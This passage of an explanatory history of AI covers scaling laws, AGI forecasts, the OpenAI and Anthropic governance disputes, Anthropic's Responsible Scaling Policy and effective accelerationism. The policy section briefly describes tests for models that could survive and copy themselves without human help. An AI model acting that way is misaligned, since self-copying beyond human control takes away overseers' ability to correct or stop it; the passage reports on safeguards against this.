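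| Value or topic | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation (working on new cases) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Any mention of a need in society | 32% |
| Any mention of possible harm | 2% |

Only 4 per cent of the papers argued rigorously that the work met a need in society. The share with an author from a company rose from 24 per cent in the earlier two years to 55 per cent in the later two.

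Deciding which values a sentence expresses takes judgment. Pairs of readers agreed 87 per cent of the time, but only moderately after correcting for chance. They agreed much more on which values were most common. The gap between 96 per cent and 2 per cent is far too large for a few disputed sentences to explain.

Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers define these values in ways that concentrate power. That is plausible for performance, since a company with more chips can more easily get the top score. But it is an interpretation of the papers that can't be established from the labels. The study also covers what researchers wrote to get past conference reviewers, who may expect a technical paper to discuss only technical matters. A researcher who worried about harm might have said so elsewhere. Even so, the counts fit Agre's account of how AI researchers settled arguments in the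 1980s.

### The Bitter Lesson

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay about which kinds of system win such contests. Its argument has four premises.

1. The price of computation falls exponentially, so anyone who waits slightly longer than a typical research project will have far more of it.
2. Researchers like to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, and this always helps in the short term.
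3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that could use more computation.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, which keep improving as computation grows.

He concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering things and leave the discoveries to the machine.

Sutton's evidence is a series of cases in which methods built on human expertise lost to search or learning. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

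These are good cases, though Sutton picked them knowing how they had ended. The last one also complicates the lesson, because vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. Convolution builds in a human assumption that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right, and that assumption went on helping for decades. So some human knowledge stays useful as systems scale, and Sutton gives no rule for identifying it in advance.

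Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thinks people should stop trying to write them down. Dreyfus had said much the same about everyday background knowledge and saw this as a reason to expect AI to fail, but Sutton concludes that the machine should learn that knowledge for itself.

In Sutton's account nobody needs a large budget, because computation gets cheaper for everyone. But a company in a hurry can spend more now instead of waiting for the price to fall. If the price halves every two years, spending ten times as much saves nearly seven years. Whether that is worth the money depends on what the extra computation will do, which the essay gives no way to calculate.

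### A formula for the return on compute

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and several members, including Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic.

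For each model they measured the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large amount of text that the model has not seen. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect guesser would have a loss of zero. The main result was

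L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, and C is the training compute in petaflop-days, assuming that the builders pick the best model size for that amount of compute and train it efficiently. One petaflop-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. The exponent α, about 0.050, sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The constant C₀, about 310 million petaflop-days, sets the height of the curve. Its value has no deeper meaning because it depends on how the software splits text into tokens.

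Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so a hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 0.79. The last column below converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss relative to first row | Predicted loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
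| 10 | 0.89 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 1.68 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 3.8 |

These returns are poor by most standards, since halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. But the formula was valuable because the loss fell so regularly that engineers could fit the curve to small, cheap models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. Similar curves related the loss to the number of parameters and to the amount of training text. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

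Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their equations contradicted one another beyond about 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and they expected the laws to fail at or before that point. The last row of the table therefore probably describes a model that nobody could build.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and his colleagues compared their equations to the thermodynamics of gases and hoped that somebody would find the "statistical mechanics" underneath, a theory of why the equations hold. Deep learning, which LeCun had compared to the steam engine, now had some measurements but still no theory to explain them. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) described the reason for the power law as still unclear.

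Moore's law held partly because companies planned around it. Expecting a model's loss to fall doesn't make it fall, so scaling laws depend less on belief. But somebody has to pay for each tenfold increase in compute, and a reliable curve made it much easier to ask for the money.

### The correction of 2022

In the first version of the scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues advised that a company with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion. Both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

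Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that these models were far too big for their training. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and fitted the results in three different ways. One of them used the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for too little training. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data (this α is not the earlier one). Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to learn from less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that if α and β are about equal, the best ratio of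 text to parameters stays nearly constant as the budget grows. Hoffmann and colleagues found that α and β were close and that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

With ten times the compute, a company should make both the model and the training text about 3.2 times larger. The earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed learning-rate schedule for every model. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model, and engineers lower it as training proceeds. Losses measured partway through the fixed schedule were worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have achieved, which skewed the comparison between model size and data. The team had also used mostly much smaller models.

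To test the new rule, the DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent, and it needed less compute to run. Although this was only one comparison at full size, it directly tested the rule's prediction, and the prediction was correct.

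For about two years, some of the best-funded laboratories in the world used their compute inefficiently because they followed a rule that nobody had checked carefully enough. They found the mistake by running the kind of plain, systematic experiment Rahimi had asked for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model costs less each time someone uses it.

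### Lower loss and new abilities

Kaplan and colleagues warned that researchers still had to check whether lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks, and that a smooth loss curve might hide sudden changes in ability. They compared the curve to economic growth, which can look steady for decades without showing which inventions are behind it.

Gradual improvement at each step of a task can look like a sudden new ability to do the whole task. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish the task about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will finish about 82 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only the model's average loss can't tell when the new ability will appear.

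Chinchilla's exam results were harder to predict than its loss. The DeepMind team had predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would have a lower loss. But 73 skilled forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4 per cent on average, and Chinchilla beat that more than a year early. It scored higher than Gopher overall but slightly lower in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

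The scaling laws turned one part of the AGI problem into a matter of budget, because a company could estimate what loss a model would reach for a given level of spending. Whether a model with any achievable loss would be generally intelligent was still an open question, and people answered it according to what they already believed.

### Situational Awareness

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and wrote that this required no belief in science fiction, only in straight lines on a graph.

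He counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to a summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms were adding the equivalent of another half. Together they multiply "effective compute" by ten each year, and by 10,000 in four years. Chinese laboratories, which had fewer advanced chips, later worked especially hard on algorithms. He also included gains from "unhobbling", which means removing limits on how a model can use its abilities, for instance by turning a chatbot into an agent that can use a computer.

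Aschenbrenner then explained the numbers by comparing the models to students. He put GPT-2, from 2019, at roughly the level of a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, at the level of a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size would produce a model able to do the work of an AI researcher, which could then speed up AI research.

This is a better argument than Kurzweil's, because it counts progress in software as well as the price of computation. Its weak step is converting compute into school years. On the 2020 formula, 10,000 times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.63, and no formula converts that into a level of schooling. GPT-4 already answered legal questions better than any teenager but made mistakes that a child wouldn't. Aschenbrenner placed two models on a human scale by judgment and drew a line through them. Kannegieter (2024) objected soon afterwards, in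 *AI Timelines and National Security*, that the forecast depended on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

The inputs also depended partly on the forecast itself. Compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year only if investors keep paying for it, and an essay that persuades them to do so helps sustain that growth. Axios reported that by the time the essay appeared, Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. That gave him an interest in being believed, although it also meant that he was acting on his own forecast.

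His general advice to trust the trend lines has held up well. *Retrospective Book Review*, written a little over a third of the way through his timetable, called its record remarkable. People who extrapolated from 2024 did better than those who expected progress to stall. But abilities can keep improving on trend without reaching AGI by the predicted date, and a forecast that calls an event "strikingly plausible" isn't proved wrong if the event doesn't happen. Companies later set their own dates for automated research.

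### Researchers and engineers

If progress depends on running very large experiments well, a person who can keep thousands of chips working together may matter more than one with a clever idea about network design. Companies changed their job titles to reflect this. Anthropic's *Join the team*, an undated careers page, says the old boundary between research and engineering "dissolved with the advent of large models". Anthropic gives everyone hired for either kind of work the title Member of Technical Staff, which OpenAI also uses. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had a doctorate, about half had previous experience of machine learning, and engineers were often the first authors of its papers. One of its stated values, "Do the simple thing that works", seems consistent with Sutton's argument.

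The merger was incomplete, since a shared title removes differences in status more easily than differences in training. Anthropic also reported that most applicants were clearly stronger in one of the two skills, and it advised engineers to apply as engineers.

In July 2025, Elon Musk publicly objected to an advertisement for "researchers and engineers" by an employee of his AI company, xAI. He said the distinction disguised a two-tier system and that xAI was deleting it that day. According to NDTV, he added, "There are only engineers. Researcher is a relic term from academia."

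LeCun objected. Research needs a long horizon and few demands from managers or products, he argued in remarks reported in The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research*, so a company that judges researchers by the same criteria as engineers may kill off breakthroughs. His models were the old industrial laboratories, including Bell Labs, which also called its scientists Members of Technical Staff, so the title alone can't do much harm. His objection in 2025 is consistent with his defence of engineering in 2017, because he was defending people who tried things before they had a product, as he had earlier defended those who did so before they had a theory. Neural networks needed time to develop without either.

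He has since staked his reputation and investors' money on this view. The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure* describes his billion-dollar start-up, AMI Labs, as a bet that the leading companies' whole approach is wrong.

### The AAAI survey and the results of 2026

Many academics shared LeCun's doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by 24 experienced researchers and a survey of 475 people. TechSpot reported that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The report's reasons for doubt, as summarised by The Decoder, included poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning after training, no humanlike memory for events, and a weak grasp of cause and effect and of the physical world.

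According to van der Weij, about 67 per cent of the respondents were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies. The respondents were therefore mostly not the people deciding how to spend the largest budgets. Van der Weij also notes that 77 per cent put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing AGI. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and the AAAI (2025) report cautions that only 31 per cent took the questions on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 per cent may describe considerably fewer than 475 people.

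Experts have underestimated it before. The same report says that five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with plain English instructions.

AI systems have improved greatly since the survey, and anyone who took it to mean that systems built around language models had little room left to improve was wrong. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes the complaint about planning much harder to defend. AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores for their AI systems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in mathematics, according to *Early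 Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026).

Whether the 76 per cent were wrong about scaling is less clear, because developers changed their methods while they increased their compute. They used rewards to train models on problems with checkable answers, let them reason at length before replying, and had them work as agents with tools. The 2020 formula covers none of these changes. A sceptic can call them the new ideas that the field was missing, while an enthusiast can call them the current approach with more compute. They fit Sutton's position fairly well, since he had recommended search and learning in general and never claimed that predicting the next word would be enough. Separating the two explanations would require running 2024 methods with 2026 levels of compute, and no company has much reason to pay for that.

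Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for AI, because a computer can check a formal proof and so provide the kind of score that made games convenient for DeepMind. Nobody can score a year of nursing or diplomacy in the same way, and a system could prove a great theorem without being able to learn a new job while doing it.

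## Builders who feared the technology and the institutions they designed, 2021 to 2026

Some of the researchers who worked out the scaling laws at OpenAI found them alarming. If more spending reliably bought a more capable model, dangerous models might be only a few years away, and no government was ready for them. In 2021 a group of these researchers founded Anthropic to build the same technology more carefully. They didn't entirely trust themselves to resist commercial pressure, so they designed unusual rules for their company, as OpenAI had done earlier.

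### The case for careful builders

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he began as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medicine. He soon saw serious risks as well, and wondered whether he should work in the field. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back, though people often talked as if that chance were fixed.

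That would justify careful work at an existing company, but justifying a new one requires more assumptions. One, which Altman made in 2015, is that somebody will build AGI anyway. Another is that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the company has to build such models to study them, and that commercial success helps pay for them. The company also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its precautions.

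Some evidence supports this last hope. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such policies.

### The objection that careful builders speed up the race

Herbst argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* (2026) that the companies race because they are afraid of one another. Each chief executive thinks he is the one to trust with AGI. OpenAI's founders feared Hassabis, and Anthropic's founders lost confidence in OpenAI, so two attempts to make AGI safer each added a competitor.

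Some invented numbers show where the two sides disagree. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent if a careless company builds AGI first and 10 per cent if a careful one does. If a careful company enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 30 to 20 per cent. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry, and their risks rise to 45 and 20 per cent, the overall risk is 32.5 per cent, higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

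Competition has certainly affected the timing of some products, though nobody knows how many. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back. Karen Hao and a colleague later reported that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT that November partly because of rumours about Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic's caution did not prevent a race, and the company's existence may have made it start sooner.

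Critics also point to Anthropic's plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

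Herbst reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Someone who holds that view and stays must believe that Anthropic's presence, or at least his own, reduces the risk.

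### The people who left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela and several other colleagues left too, and together they founded Anthropic early in 2021. They had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and how to commercialise its models. Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

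Several of the founders were physicists. Jared Kaplan was a professor of theoretical physics, Sam McCandlish had a doctorate in physics, and Amodei had one in biophysics. Physicists often rely on a regular curve before anyone can explain it, which may be why this group trusted the scaling laws when many computer scientists didn't. The laws were a reason for the founders to worry about the technology, and the founders also based their business plan on them.

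Anthropic's founders also had close ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who helped found two of the movement's best-known organisations. Early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on AI risk, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange put in about $500 million before it collapsed in fraud. This money let the founders start with a research programme and no product. Anthropic is therefore a fairly clear case of people founding an organisation because of a belief, although its investors could also hope to profit.

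### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's older rules faced their hardest test in November 2023. The nonprofit's board had controlled the business since OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, and investors had no vote on who ran it. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

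The board had the legal right to remove Altman. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft. Even Sutskever signed, and said he regretted his part in the removal. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

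The board lost because it controlled a legal entity whose value depended on people who could leave and computers that belonged to Microsoft. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The directors gave potential supporters very little explanation. Their duty was to the mission and not to investors, so they could have held out and let the staff leave. But the same people would then have continued the same research at Microsoft, with no nonprofit in charge.

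An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, so it is unclear from this episode how staff would respond if a board tried to stop a model it could show was dangerous. The board's formal control was still too weak to keep a popular chief executive out for long.

### What the OpenAI Foundation kept

OpenAI later proposed a structure that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. It settled for a less drastic change after talks with state attorneys general. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public mission.

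According to Stokel-Walker, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the shares and can appoint and remove every director of the company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own standards. But Altman, or someone he designates, first decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

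Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that these protections are stronger than those OpenAI first proposed. She worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board.

The 2023 board lost despite having legal authority, so adding more is only a partial remedy. Still, halting one release is a much smaller step than dismissing the chief executive, and staff might well accept it. The agreement also gives the committee a possible ally outside the company.

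Sutskever tried a simpler safeguard. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This meant the company had no customers to rush it, though its investors still could. They valued it at $32 billion by April 2025, when it had published almost nothing that would let outsiders judge its methods.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

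In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may also consider the public's interests, but that status alone doesn't stop stockholders from replacing directors who do. So in 2023 Anthropic gave a special class of shares to a trust with five members, none of whom may have a financial interest in the company.

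Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company. The trustees can ask for information and receive advance notice of certain major decisions. However, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

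*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that outsiders couldn't tell how strong this override was because Anthropic had not published the details. The trust agreement was still secret in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the LessWrong writer loops (2026).

The trust was also slow to use its powers. By 2026 it could elect four of seven directors, but one of the four resigned in May, and according to loops, the seat was still empty in October. That left three directors on each side, and the rules at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

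Anthropic again changed how votes were divided when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who votes on what.

| Who votes | What they control |
|---|---|
| The trust | Four of the seven directors |
| The seven founders, voting together | 50.1 per cent of general votes, enough to elect the other three directors |
| Public shareholders | The remaining general votes, which cannot outvote united founders |
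| Employees | A few specified matters |

One of those matters could decide who controls the company. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a committee of the board can refuse the trust's choice for one designated seat, or its decision to remove that director without cause. The employees then vote on the disputed decision. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If a director sympathetic to the founders holds that seat and the employees protect that director, the founders have four votes out of seven. This helps explain Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI in 2023 the employees sided with management, and Anthropic's rules now give its employees a similar vote.

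The trustees have changed as well. The original five included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, and the interim head of Effective Ventures US, an umbrella group for effective altruist projects. Only the chairman, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. He now serves with a former central banker, a national security expert and the newest member, a physicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its*). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trust also cannot directly stop a model, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to leave such decisions to the board.

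### Safety levels for AI models

Anthropic's other safeguard, its Responsible Scaling Policy, resembled an engineering standard. The first version, published in September 2023, set safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). It covered only catastrophes that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

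| Level | What the model can do | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | None |
| 2 | Early signs of danger, such as unreliable information about biological weapons | Ordinary security, published tests, refusal of harmful requests |
| 3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of surviving and copying itself without human help | Security against theft by criminals, strong filters, attacks by expert testers before release |
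| 4 and above | Left for later | Left for later |

Testers had to look for warning signs during training. A model reached level 3 if it passed half of a set of tests for self-copying, or if it would substantially help someone deliberately cause a catastrophe. The tests had to count abilities that developers could add for less than 1 per cent of the training cost, so that a model would not qualify as safe merely because nobody had tried to bring those abilities out. Anthropic promised to pause if it could build a model but could not meet the precautions for its level. It stated in a footnote that danger from other companies' models would not make the same danger acceptable in its own.

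Anthropic's policy was a serious attempt to turn a vague fear into something engineers could check. But they had to know where the thresholds were and be able to tell when a model crossed one. Scaling laws could predict a model's loss but not its abilities, and this soon caused problems for the policy. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the company admitted after a year that one set of tests had not been designed to provide the required safety margin for further scaling, because its methods could not make confident predictions. It had also finished some tests three days late. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

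In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 precautions to a model for the first time, including filters that block dangerous questions about weapons. This was a success, because the policy made the company build safeguards before a release. In the same month, though, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

### The end of the promise to pause

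In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. It said its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Better models appeared before longer laboratory studies could finish. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to achieve the security needed at higher levels on its own, and that governments had moved slowly.

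Competition mattered too. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone “if competitors are blazing ahead”, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The 2023 footnote had ruled out a similar excuse.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the policy's rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments, including when rivals did not make similar ones. The promise was therefore weaker than it sounded. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

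The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public but nonbinding safety goals and requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In April the company gave the trust power to approve the reviewers. These changes help outsiders see problems, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop if outsiders find one.

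Amodei has since asked governments to impose the missing obligation. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that independent testers examine the most powerful models and that the government be able to block unsafe ones, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. A law would also bind his competitors, which would remove the executive's objection to acting alone.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

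Anthropic kept a different commitment at considerable cost. In 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Amodei is cautious about autonomous weapons because he thinks trained people are more likely than a drone army to object to an unlawful order.

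In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such a designation can stop military contractors from using a supplier's products in their defence work, so it threatened much more than the original contract. Anthropic sued, and the courts ruled differently, partly because the government had made designations under two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one.

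The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Amodei's case for careful builders depends on developers having that ability.

Anthropic kept its position after the government had shown how much the company could lose, which is fairly good evidence that it meant what it said. The refusal may also have pleased its staff and some of its customers. Anthropic could survive the loss, too. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion.

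### A pause without a promise

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, so the pause went further than he expected.

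The pause applies to general release, whereas the 2023 promise also covered training. Anthropic chose to pause voluntarily and can choose to stop. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, which will be hard to pay for without selling better models.

So far, Anthropic has kept only the safeguards it could maintain without falling behind its rivals, such as its weapons filters and its limits on military use. It withdrew its promise to stop training before ever having to stop. The trust has not yet opposed the founders in public, so its independence is untested.

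## Effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, 2022 to 2026

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said they were building a dangerous technology because they would do it more safely than others. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) think that caution does more harm than the technology. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, and its name plays on effective altruism. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that several people replied by asking what e/acc was. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a chip start-up, Extropic.

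Many of e/acc's enthusiasms were old. Turing Church's sympathetic blog post *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* describes the movement as really about everything people used to discuss on the Extropians' mailing lists. Verdon's main addition was an argument from physics.

### Thermodynamics and the "will of the universe"

Verdon and a co-author who goes by bayeslord published the argument in July 2022 as a list of points, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It starts from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an outside source of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and give off more of it. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In their account, life does this by copying itself, and intelligence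 does it faster by spotting patterns that lead to new resources. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" competing for those resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the meta-organisms that civilisation finds useful. They therefore think people should speed the process up, which they call following the "will of the universe". They have no particular allegiance to biological life and expect intelligence to leave it behind.

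The word "exponentially" comes from a real theorem, which Gavin Crooks proved in the 1990s. In simplified form it is

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

The left side is the probability of a change divided by the probability of the same change running backwards. ΔS is the entropy the change produces, and k is a constant of nature. A change that produces a lot of entropy, such as an egg breaking, is therefore extremely unlikely to reverse.

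But the theorem compares a change only with its own reversal. Suppose change A has a probability of 0.5 and its reversal 0.05, while change B has a probability of 0.001 and its reversal 0.000001. The ratios are 10 for A and 1,000 for B, so B produces three times as much entropy. Yet A is 500 times more likely to happen. Which future arrives depends on the obstacles along the way, and the amount of entropy at the end doesn't determine those. A library book would produce plenty of entropy by burning, but it can sit on a shelf for centuries. The entropy doesn't determine the speed of change either, which is a serious gap in effective accelerationism's use of physics to argue for going faster.

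Philosophers object to the step from what the universe favours to what people ought to do. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts don't yield a duty unless somebody adds a value, and in 1903 G. E. Moore made a similar objection to Herbert Spencer, who had tried to base ethics on evolution. Verdon and bayeslord add a value without saying so. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* first describes matter as converting free energy into entropy, but its later passage on the will of the universe describes civilisations as converting free energy into "utility". Most people want more utility, but the theorem is only about entropy, which a forest fire also produces efficiently. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but declines because the universe wants her nutrients back in the ecosystem.

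Verdon and bayeslord argue that nobody needs to worry about unfeeling machines replacing humanity, because such "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. They offer no evidence for this, and bacteria, which as far as anyone knows aren't conscious, have flourished for billions of years. In a discussion of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a defender reports that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. Consciousness is a much more attractive ideal than entropy, but it doesn't come from the physics, and an outcome's lack of value doesn't prevent it from happening.

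Verdon and bayeslord's better argument for e/acc does not depend on thermodynamics. They argue that regulators rely on simple models of a society far too complicated to predict, that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that a few corrupt people at the top can ruin the system. They also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts faster when its members vary more in fitness, and conclude that society should run many competing experiments. This argument is serious because nobody planned most of the uses people found for the computer, and an official who had to approve each one in advance would probably have blocked some of the best.

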